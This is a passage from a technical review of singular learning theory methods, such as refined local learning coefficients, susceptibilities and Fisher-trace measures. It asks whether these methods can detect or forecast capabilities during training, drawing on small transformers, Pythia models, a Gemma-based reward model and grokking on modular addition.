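Wang and colleagues ran a better test with three more training runs, using the groups from the first run to classify heads in the new ones. Most heads landed in the right group, with a few exceptions, such as a previous-token head classified as a current-token head. So the shape of a head's curve carries information about its function that transfers between runs. But this test used curves from the whole of training, so the heads had already finished developing when they were classified. To test prediction, Wang and colleagues could have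 cut the curves off at step 5,000 and tried to identify which heads would later become induction heads.

In all five of their runs, Hoogland and colleagues found a small dip in the whole-model curve before induction heads formed, but some of Wang and colleagues' new runs had no such dip. The curves for the multigram heads, however, began to fall after the second stage in all of the new runs. The component curves may therefore be more reproducible than the whole-model curve, which combines heads whose curves move in opposite directions.

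Measurements that take less computation give some of the same information as the rLLC. The trace of the Hessian, restricted to single heads, partly separates the types of head, but its curves are noisier and induction head 1:6 looks much like a multigram head. In one form of ablation, researchers replace a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. At the end of training, this ablation ranks the heads in nearly the same order as the rLLC does. Because ablation takes less computation, the rLLC is worth the extra computation only if it shows something that ablation misses.

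### The multigram circuit

The best candidate is a previously unknown circuit. A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones, such as nested brackets, may need heads in both layers combined. Wang and colleagues guessed that combining heads this way would displace some of what individual heads had memorized earlier.

To look for the displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns, and used its predictions as the correct answers when computing the loss. An rLLC estimated this way roughly measures how much a head contributes to predicting simple multigrams. For each head of the two-layer model, they plotted this rLLC over training and compared the curve with the one for ordinary text. The two curves were similar early on and began to diverge in the third stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

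The simple-multigram estimates fell most for the induction circuit's heads, which were taking on other work, and for the multigram heads in the first layer. The second group was a surprise, because ablation showed that these heads helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that they had begun passing information to multigram heads in the second layer, and tested this in three ways:

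- At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mainly hurt the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, it mainly hurt the closing of brackets, which is also the specialty of head 1:5 in the second layer.
- They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded what head 1:5 then produced, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run of the model. This isolates what 1:5 gets from those heads. The loss on nested brackets rose from about the time they had predicted. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.
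- The composition scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose together during the fourth stage.

This is good evidence that refined estimates can lead researchers to an unknown mechanism. However, Wang and colleagues had to run ablations and read examples after training had finished to learn that the mechanism handles nested brackets, which the estimates did not show. They also had to think of comparing the model with a one-layer transformer, which was a good guess about this architecture. The equivalent comparison for a large model isn't obvious.

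### Susceptibilities

The rLLC requires a new round of sampling for every new kind of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Structural Inference* by asking how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a particular kind of text. They call this response a susceptibility.

Suppose a small fraction h of the training text gives way to new text. The loss L becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The sampler now draws parameter settings with weight exp(−t(L + hΔL)), where t is the inverse temperature. Let φ be the rise in the original loss when only the chosen component's parameters vary. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h, setting h to zero and dividing by t gives

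χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The formula uses only samples from the original distribution, so the same samples work for any number of new texts, or even for single tokens. Apart from constant factors and some approximation, χ is the rate at which the component's rLLC estimate changes as the new text enters the mixture.

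After Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, a negative χ means that the head normally helps predict a particular token, because changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely. A positive χ means that the head normally suppresses the token, because those changes tend to make it more likely.

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the same small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second pattern accounted for 1.8 percent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 percent in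 the second. It separated the induction circuit's heads and the current-token head from all the others. The same split appeared in all four training runs.

The analysis thus recovered the circuit without using a list of its heads. But the circuit appeared in only a small share of the variance, and Baker and colleagues could recognize it there because earlier work had already identified it. A similar pattern from an unknown mechanism would be easy to overlook or dismiss as noise.

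In the comparison of two heads on two kinds of text, susceptibilities were also almost uncorrelated with the change in each token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information. It also means that ablation can't confirm the susceptibilities for individual tokens, so these need to be checked another way.

The cost rises with the number of components because each one needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues paid about $2,000 to measure all 384 attention heads in one checkpoint of Pythia-410M, and $5,000 to do the same for Pythia-1.4B. Pythia is a family of open language models with published training checkpoints, and the names give the number of parameters. At that rate, 20 checkpoints of the larger model would cost $100,000, though Baker and colleagues expect a subset of the heads to be enough.

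### Finding patterns without choosing them first

Researchers can compute susceptibilities for every token in a sample of text, then group tokens that affect the heads similarly and see what the tokens in each group have in common. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this for the three-million-parameter model at several points in training. They used UMAP, a program that plots high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, keeping neighboring points together where possible.

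Tokens that complete a repeated sequence separated from other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads formed. Their average susceptibilities began to change slowly around step 2,000, roughly when the composition scores began to rise. This change might be an early sign of the induction circuit. But the averages for other kinds of tokens were changing quickly in the same period, and computing the average for these tokens requires knowing that repeated sequences are worth tracking.

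The picture also showed an unexpected cluster of whitespace tokens, which had separated from the main body by step 9,000. Tokens farther out had more whitespace before them, in some cases hundreds of characters. This suggests that the model learned to count spaces, perhaps to predict the indentation of code. The researchers interpreted the cluster only after finding it, and they have not explained how the model counts. The cluster may also be partly due to the model's small vocabulary, which makes separate space tokens unusually common.

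Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, replaced the visual inspection with an algorithm and applied it to Pythia-14M. They measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, linked each token to its nearest neighbors, and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. The algorithm found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are the opening brackets in f(x) and in list labels such as (a). Words such as "will", "must" and "should", by contrast, share a cluster.

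Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simple features with only a few active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 percent). Some mismatches are unsurprising because the available autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M.

The same groups of tokens also stayed close together in every larger model tested up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yet searching the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model should respond to more patterns, so the method is probably missing many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and that distances become noisier as the number of heads grows.

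Their theory gives a reason why this could eventually work as a forecast. It treats the data as a mixture of patterns, each explaining why certain tokens follow certain contexts. A model's response to a pattern should be close to zero until the model develops structure for it, so a new cluster would be a sign that this structure is forming. But the 510 clusters come from a model that had already finished training. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labeled the clusters, and the researchers then reviewed the labels. Most describe punctuation, grammar or formatting, and none corresponds to an ability that a developer would worry about.

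### Which data a transition depends on

Influence functions measure how giving one training example more weight would change a model's loss on another. Most methods calculate them only for the finished model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks them throughout training, using the same sampler as the LLC. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together across the sampled weights, training on one should help with the other.

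Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability p to an old solution and 1 − p to a new one, and the average losses of the two solutions differ by a on one example and by b on another. The possibility of switching then adds p(1 − p)ab to the covariance between the losses on those examples. This term is 0.25ab at p = 0.5, 0.09ab at 0.9 and about 0.01ab at 0.99. The paper therefore predicts that influence peaks halfway through the transition, and most strongly for the examples on which the solutions differ most. Finding those examples would be a principled way to identify what the model is learning.

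However, the formula assumes that the samples include both solutions. In practice, the sampler stays close to one checkpoint, so it can detect this effect only if the new solution is nearby.

The prediction held up well in a small linear network that learned to describe animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" at first, then hurt its performance on "sparrow" while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the categories separated. The researchers also retrained the network with one example left out for a short period, and the omission mattered most when the example's measured influence was at its peak.

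The evidence about timing is less clear for language models. The researchers retrained Pythia-14M, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and measured influence between random sequences that each repeat themselves. This influence rose sharply as induction heads formed, but the heads' induction score, a simpler and direct measure of how strongly they attend to the right earlier token, began to rise just before the influence did.

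A second experiment tested whether influence can be used to tell when a model is ready to learn something. The researchers trained a three-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and quadrupled the weight of induction tokens for 500 steps at different times. Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Adding weight before step 2,000 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and adding it between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference. Adding it later made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. In the run without extra weight, the influence between induction tokens began to change rapidly after step 2,000, in the direction that means training on one helps with another.

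This result is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because the researchers changed the training and the outcome changed with it. However, they compared single runs, and the result would be more convincing with several random starts. The influence measurements helped show when to intervene, but the researchers had already chosen induction as the capability to measure.

### What a test of identification would require

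None of these experiments shows that refined measurements can identify a capability before a model has it. To use the rLLC, researchers have to choose the component and the text. If they choose code and the estimate rises, they learn that the component's parameters matter more for predicting code, but not whether the model is learning indentation, variable names or how to find security flaws. Susceptibility clusters require fewer choices, but researchers have so far interpreted the clusters after finding them.

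A fair test also has to rule out easier ways of guessing what a model will learn next. Small language models seem to learn bigrams, multigrams and induction in much the same order in every run, so someone who knew only the step number could often guess correctly. Researchers would have to vary the order, perhaps by changing the weight of particular patterns at particular times, as in the experiment with induction tokens. They could also remove a pattern from some training sets so that the matching capability never appears.

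Suppose researchers choose three capabilities to predict, such as continuing repeated sequences, closing nested brackets and counting spaces. Before training the test models, they would set a behavioral criterion for each capability and choose the components, texts and sampler settings to use. They would develop a prediction rule on one set of runs, then apply it to new runs using only checkpoints from before the model meets any of the criteria. The rule would have to predict which capability will appear next, or that none of the three will.

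The rule would need to be more accurate than rules that use only the step number, the loss on each kind of text, or direct measurements such as composition and induction scores. The comparison with the loss on each kind of text is especially important. If the loss on nested brackets is already falling faster than the loss on other text, we can guess what the model is learning without running thousands of sampling steps.

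Even success would show only that researchers can use the measurements to choose from a list. To test the measurements on an unforeseen capability, one team would secretly alter the training data. A second team would see only the measurements and write down what it expected the model to learn, and a third would turn that description into behavioral tests for later checkpoints. The second team would still need a sample that includes text where the capability affects the model's predictions, because otherwise no token's susceptibility could reveal it.

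## Measurements on language models with billions of parameters

To follow the LLC through the training of a large model, researchers need its checkpoints, and few developers publish them. The main exception is Pythia, a set of models released in 2023 for studying how language models change with training and size. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare a small model with a large one that has seen the same data. If a change starts and finishes between two checkpoints, it appears as a single jump, and researchers can't tell which of two indicators moved first.

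People who say that LLC estimation "scales" may mean that the sampler runs on a large model and returns a stable estimate, that the estimate is close to the true LLC, or that it is informative about the model's capabilities. There is good evidence that the sampler runs. Nobody can check the estimate's accuracy directly, because the true LLC of a large transformer is unknown. Researchers have done the least testing on the link to capabilities, which is the most important of the three for monitoring.

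### Running the sampler, and what it costs

In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. Sampling takes more memory than training, but the usual ways of splitting a model across processors keep this manageable. Timaeus also found that a few hundred draws from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements even for large models, which it called "a remarkable empirical fact". This eased a bigger worry than memory, which was that larger models would need far more samples.

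Chains can agree closely even if none of them has reached the distribution that the theory requires, so consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. In a model with a billion parameters, random noise of a given size raises the loss by nearly the same amount every time, because the effects of many small independent changes average out.

A single estimate of the local learning coefficient takes a moderate amount of compute. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) report in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that one estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. At that rate, estimates for all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on one GPU. Finer measurements take much more compute. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used about 2,000 hours on newer B200 GPUs for one checkpoint of a 9-billion-parameter model, because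 they had to compute the loss separately on tens of thousands of training examples.

### Compressibility as an outside check

Urdshals and colleagues had no true LLC to compare their estimates with, so they tested whether the estimates predict how much compression a model can withstand, as a measure of complexity should.

The connection comes from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a way of shortening messages. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model, then the data in a code that gives short codewords to whatever the model considers likely. A more precise description of the model shortens the second part of the message but lengthens the first. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the model can match the data distribution exactly, some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only

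λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

These are the same complexity terms as in Watanabe's free energy formula. A solution with a lower LLC takes fewer bits to describe.

For practical compression they offer a looser argument. Quantization rounds every parameter to the nearest point on a grid, so that each takes fewer bits to store. With d parameters and a grid spacing of h, one cell of the grid has a volume of about h^d. A cell can fit inside the region where the loss stays within ε of the minimum only if its volume is no larger than that region's, which is about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives the number of bits per parameter:

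b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, then, the bits needed should increase in proportion to λ.

The formula can't be taken literally at the experiments' settings. Urdshals and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5, for which the logarithm is 1, and their LLC estimates were in the hundreds. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, an LLC of 500 would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter. Even the highest possible LLC, half the parameter count, would give only half a bit per parameter, and storing a choice between two values takes one bit. The experiments therefore test whether complexity and compressibility rise together, but they don't test whether the formula is right.

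Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that kept the rise in loss within a tolerance of 0.5. That is a large rise, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 40 percent, but other tolerances gave similar curves. They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models.

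| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the grid's range chosen to minimize the loss | Linear over selected checkpoints, with R² of about 0.98 or higher |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest parameter | Models with higher estimates need finer grids, but the linear fit is worse |
| Factorization, which replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones | Models with higher estimates mostly compress less, but the curve flattens late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
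| Noise proportional to each parameter | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less noise |
| Noise of the same size for every parameter | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

The R² of 0.98 comes from fits that leave out the checkpoints where the relation bends. In models above 70 million parameters, the LLC estimate also rises smoothly with the training step. The number of grid points needed rises too, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting it against the step gives much the same picture as plotting it against the LLC. Almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would therefore fit well. Removing the effect of the training step before comparing the two would have made the test stricter.

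The study left out checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed to become unstable. This is understandable, but the unstable period would have been a good test of whether the estimated local learning coefficient and compressibility still moved together.

The smooth rise also suggests that developmental stages may be hard to find in large models. The curve for the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied had plateaus and a dip. Pythia's earliest stages may have ended before step 2,000, where these measurements begin, but the larger models show no obvious boundaries after that.

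### Changing the training data of a reward model

Wang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model is a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. It started from Google's Gemma 2 and learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Reward models tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers regardless of quality, and Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how much each training pair counts.

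Wang and colleagues sampled parameter settings around the trained model and measured how the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs covaried with the loss on the RM-Bench benchmark. These covariances are susceptibilities, like those that Baker and colleagues measured in small models. A comparison in RM-Bench is easy if the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and hard if the worse answer is. Wang and colleagues calculated weights for the training pairs that should make the model worse on the easy comparisons and better on the hard ones, then retrained it from the start with those weights.

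Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on the easy ones. The overall score hardly changed. A control that reweighted pairs by length alone overshot the target and reduced performance on a second benchmark much more.

As a side effect, the retrained model became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal, falling 44.1 points on easy comparisons of that kind. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. When they restored these pairs to their normal weight and retrained, about two-thirds of the damage disappeared.

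This is the best evidence that samples from a model of this size carry usable information, because acting on them changed the model roughly as intended. It doesn't show that the samples came from the right distribution, and Wang and colleagues say the relationship between the two is "not under good theoretical control". The changes in weight were also too large for the linear theory behind them, so the theory could supply only a direction. The control also doesn't show whether ordinary influence functions, which need no sampler, would have picked out the same pairs.

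The experiment's main limitation for tracking development is that it measured one finished model, so it produced no LLC curve. The researchers also chose in advance which behavior to measure.

### A circuit identified without the LLC

Ji and colleagues studied a mechanism that they had confirmed by other means and could follow through training, which the other large-model work lacks. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets of up to four types, such as ( [ ] { } ). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. A program can find the right closing bracket with a stack, a list where it adds each opening bracket to the end and removes the last entry at each closing bracket. The task is artificial, but researchers can calculate the correct value of every intermediate quantity at every position.

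Pythia-1B is mediocre at predicting closing brackets. At the end of training, its top prediction is correct at 59.5 percent of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too, and among the four closing brackets alone it ranks the right one first 86 percent of the time. It acquired the skill gradually, so the experiment doesn't test whether any measurement can detect a sudden transition.

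The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each component, then restored components one at a time in a damaged model until it regained 80 percent of its normal preference for the correct bracket. After further tests of each component's function, they arrived at a circuit of 26 components. Nine components in the first layer encode the token, and eight more update the stack. Five heads then look up which type of bracket to close, an MLP converts that type into a closing bracket, and three later MLPs shape the final prediction.

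In a test of this account, removing the part of the circuit's internal activity that encodes the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at around 60 percent.

Ji and colleagues then measured all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They replaced the usual sampler with a method that moves each component's parameters in random directions, by amounts that barely change the predictions, and uses exact second derivatives to find the Fisher information. From this they calculated the Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature in every direction, and a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold. The quadratic formula for the LLC estimate becomes the trace when the inverse temperature t is low or the localization is strong, and half the count when t is high. The count is closer to what the LLC is supposed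 to be.

### What follows the circuit's development

At every checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also ablated each component and measured how much the predictions changed. They then tested whether a component's geometry and its ablation effect changed together from one checkpoint to the next. The table gives median rank correlations after controlling for task loss, weight size and training step. The second column of numbers uses the typical ablation effect across the whole model instead of the component's own.

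| Measurement | Own ablation effect | Model-wide ablation effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace has a correlation of 0.51 with that component's ablation effect, but it follows the model-wide ablation effect almost exactly as well. The trace therefore mostly reflects a trend that all the components share, and it is of little use for identifying which of them is developing. It does contain some component-specific signal, because for 82 percent of components the trace matched the component's own ablation effect better than it typically matched those of other components.

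The count of constrained directions is much more specific to each component, but it correlates only weakly with which components matter for the task (0.09 for the circuit). Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. This increases the curvature in those directions, and therefore the trace, but the number of constrained directions stays about the same.

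The LLC ignores steepness by definition, so even a perfect measurement of it might miss a model that is getting better at something it already does weakly. The LLC may be better suited to detecting new mechanisms than the strengthening of existing ones, and a dangerous capability could develop either way.

The measurement in the last row of the table does best, but it is nearly an ablation. It records how the predictions change when the component's output gets slightly larger or smaller, and an ablation reduces that output to zero.

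These correlations all compare changes over the same interval, usually 1,000 steps, so they cannot show whether one quantity changes before the other and could give early warning.

Measuring components one at a time can also understate their combined effect. The eight heads in the first layer can partly compensate for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

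### Is there a number to estimate?

If a loss is exactly quadratic, its LLC is half the number of directions with any curvature, and the estimate should level off at that value as t increases. In Pythia-1B, the estimate never leveled off but grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in t over the range that Ji and colleagues used for the count, and even faster beyond that range. There were always more directions with slightly less curvature, so any count depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

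Even the shape of a curve over training can depend on the units. The table below shows half the Fisher trace for one of the heads that look up the bracket type. The rows differ only in whether Ji and colleagues scaled the random moves to the final model's weights or to the weights at the step being measured.

| Step | 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves scaled to the final weights | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
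| Moves scaled to the weights at that step | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

The estimated LLC falls by half and then recovers in the first row, but rises throughout in the second. Ji and colleagues preferred the first because a given move then corresponds to the same change in the parameters throughout training. The true LLC would be the same in both cases, but nobody can measure it here.

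For the final checkpoint, they also estimated the LLC of every component with a sampler that rejects bad steps and stays close to the trained weights. The estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. But the estimates also had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so sampling added almost no information beyond it.

The correlation with ablation fell from 0.64 on the artificial strings to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where it was slightly negative among attention heads alone. The natural text contained only 177 scored brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. With noise of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations were higher, at 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

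The LLC estimate can add something to Fisher information only if the loss is not exactly quadratic. When the weights moved so little that the predictions stayed nearly the same, the non-quadratic part typically made up about 0.03 percent of the estimate. With larger moves, it added 34 percent in the first-layer MLP at step 2,000, while the circuit was forming, and 3 percent at the end of training. But moves that large in the MLPs changed the predictions too much to count as local, and the non-quadratic part followed a trend common to all components, so it did not identify the ones in the circuit.

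One modest exception was a measure by Ji and colleagues of how changing one component alters the model's response to another, which Fisher information leaves out. For pairs of components in the circuit, this measure had a correlation of about 0.15 with how much the effect of removing both differed from the sum of their separate effects. For control pairs, the correlation was 0.05.

### What the standard sampler does to the model

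Ji and colleagues also ran plain SGLD, the sampler used for most published LLC estimates, on five components of Pythia-1B and on the whole model, at four checkpoints. The table shows how far the weights typically moved relative to their size, and the final model's loss on closing brackets, which is normally 1.38.

| Settings | Movement relative to weight size | Loss of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
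| Standard localization (γ = 100, t = 636), small steps | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| The same, with steps ten times larger | 6.9 | 3.42 |
| Very weak localization (t = 1.77) | 4.8 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 | 1.41 |

A loss of 10.56 is barely better than the 10.83 from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens, so the sampler had in effect destroyed the model. With standard localization and small steps, the loss fell below its normal value because the sampler was also training the model on the bracket strings. Across the runs at standard settings, at least 21 of every 24 estimates were negative.

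Tuning doesn't solve this. To keep the weights from moving more than 5 percent of their typical size, γ would have to be about 700,000. The pull toward the checkpoint and the random noise then overwhelm the loss gradient, so the sampler produces the same random cloud around the checkpoint as it would without the loss. The average rise in loss over such a cloud is essentially the Fisher trace again. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers have to explicitly restrict the samples to weight settings that preserve the model's predictions.

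Over the course of training, however, the estimates from the weakly localized sampler rose and fell with how well a linear function of the model's activations predicted the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after the usual corrections, and none of the local measurements had a correlation nearly as high. When changes between adjacent checkpoints were compared instead, the correlation was 0.02. The estimates therefore shared a slow trend with something the model was learning but gave no information about when the model learned it.

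### What this means for earlier estimates

Ji and colleagues did not test the adaptive sampler that Urdshals and colleagues used, which Hitchcock and Hoogland had found more reliable in small networks. But the published settings suggest the same difficulty. Urdshals and colleagues' estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by t, which they set to 30. An estimate of 100 therefore means that the sampled models' loss was on average about 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's, so they typically gave the correct token about 1/28 of the probability that the checkpoint gave it. In their compression experiments, Urdshals and colleagues allowed a rise of only 0.5.

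So the estimates for large Pythia models probably measure how badly a model performs after heavy damage, rather than how freely its parameters can move while it keeps working. This could be why they track compressibility, since coarse rounding is another kind of damage. Robustness to damage may be worth measuring, but the theory behind the LLC concerns tolerances close to zero and is little help in interpreting a rise of 3.3.

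SLT researchers could reply that a general language model is probably not at a minimum for bracket strings alone, so the negative estimates were to be expected and should be rarer on ordinary training text. They could also argue that a low t is a reasonable choice of scale. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts like a resolution setting, so using a low t would be a deliberate choice to leave out the fine detail of the landscape. Even then, someone still has to show which resolution is right for detecting capabilities.

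Researchers could reply most convincingly by running the adaptive sampler on the same 144 components and reporting how far the weights and predictions move. The results would answer the objection if the estimates followed the circuit's components better than the Fisher trace does, and kept doing so when the settings changed. Repeating the study with other tasks and models would also be useful, since Ji and colleagues studied a single skill in a single training run.

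### The distance to current frontier models

Timaeus planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. In November 2026, the largest models in Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work were still Pythia-6.9B and the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Wang and colleagues improved a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model by reusing the weights calculated for the smaller Gemma model, without sampling the larger one. The same weights helped much less on a Llama model with a different architecture.

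Timaeus describes frontier models as having hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 300 billion would be more than 30 times as large as the largest model sampled and 300 times as large as the one with the bracket circuit. Frontier models also gain abilities from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Urdshals and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't yet cover those abilities.

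For a 300-billion-parameter model, estimating the local learning coefficient would probably be much easier than finding a mechanism that researchers understand well enough to check the estimate against. If the compute needed grew in proportion to the parameter count, one estimate would take about 150 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what training the model takes.

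## Delayed generalization: does the estimate move before test accuracy?

In grokking, a model fits its training data early but generalizes to unseen examples only much later, often abruptly. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. *ILDR* (2026) describes delays of thousands of training steps after the training loss flattens, during which the network's internal representations keep reorganizing. An indicator that detects this reorganization could move before test accuracy does.

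### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 53 hours, 50 + 10 = 7, because the hand passes 53 and starts again. There are 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible sums. Researchers typically train a network on some of them, perhaps 40 percent, and keep the rest for validation. A network can fit the training sums by storing each answer, but to solve the other 1,700 or so it needs a general method, such as representing numbers as angles and adding them with trigonometry.

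*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers a speculative explanation of why a network would switch from memorizing to a general method. Memorizing more training examples requires more complexity, while the complexity of the general method doesn't depend on the number of examples. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, can then favor the general method if there is just enough data.

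Grokking is a clean test of timing because it separates fitting the training data from generalizing, which usually overlap. Once a network has fit the training data, a falling training loss can't explain much of the change in an indicator. It is easy to define when a network generalizes, and the networks are small enough to train hundreds of times. Some never generalize, and those runs can reveal false alarms, where the indicator moves but test accuracy never rises.

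By the free energy formula, if two solutions have the same training loss, a Bayesian learner favors the one with the lower LLC. If the solution that generalizes has the lower LLC, the LLC should fall during grokking, though the formula doesn't predict when.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the size of the change in free energy is related to the length of the delay. Of 500 small networks trained on arithmetic modulo 53, 168 grokked. Across those runs, the fitted line sloped in the predicted direction, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in delay. This isn't surprising, since the delay may depend more on the barrier between the two solutions than on the difference in their free energy. Lakkapragada suggests measuring that barrier next.

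### The first measurements

The first LLC estimates for modular addition came from a weekend hackathon in October 2023. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) compared networks that had learned the general method with networks that could only memorize. The second group was trained on a random operation instead of addition, with no rule to discover except that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter.

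For the networks that generalized, the estimate was close to 8p, where p is the clock size. Their theory gave a minimum of 4p for a network with a single addition circuit, but every network had learned at least four. The number of circuits had little effect on the estimate. At p = 53, the networks had four to seven circuits, but their estimates stayed within about 10 percent of one another.

For the memorizing networks, the estimate grew roughly with the square of p. Up to p = 25, it matched the number of memorized examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, these rules give about 200 for generalizing networks and 500 for memorizing ones. The quadratic fit was worse for larger p, where the networks had trouble memorizing every example.

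This is good evidence that the estimate can distinguish the two kinds of solution in trained networks. But the networks had learned different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to the estimate when a single network switches from one kind of solution to the other.

Panickssery and Vaintrob therefore also tracked the estimate during training. To keep the sampler from drifting toward lower loss, they let it move only at right angles to the gradient. They reported that the estimate, calculated from training data alone, closely followed the validation loss. A reader of the post doubted this because they couldn't find the start of generalization in the LLC curve. The curve only began to rise more steeply around that time, and the reader thought the falling training loss could explain the change. Panickssery and Vaintrob also warned that estimates made during training depend heavily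 on the sampler settings.

### Formulas for the two solutions

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, studied a two-layer network simple enough for exact formulas. (They later retitled the paper *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.) Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible first number and one for every possible second number. It adds the two weights for the given pair of numbers and squares the result. The second layer combines these squares into a score for each of the p possible answers.

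A hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones, for a total of 3p. Doubling all its incoming weights makes its square four times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by four cancels the effect. One direction is therefore free, and the unit has 3p − 1 constrained directions. If K hidden units are active and none duplicates another's work, the LLC is half the total:

λ (generalizing) = K(3p − 1) / 2

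For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues use a description of early training in which the first layer hardly moves from its random starting values while the second layer fits the data. They freeze the first layer and count only directions in the second, which gives

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ (memorizing) ≤ pK/2

for networks that are wide enough to learn modular addition but much narrower than p². Their argument is that grokking takes the network from a solution with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC.

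### The order depends on idle units

With the values from their main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give the opposite order:

| Solution | Active hidden units | LLC from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, first layer frozen | 1,024 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing | 1,024 | 80,896 |
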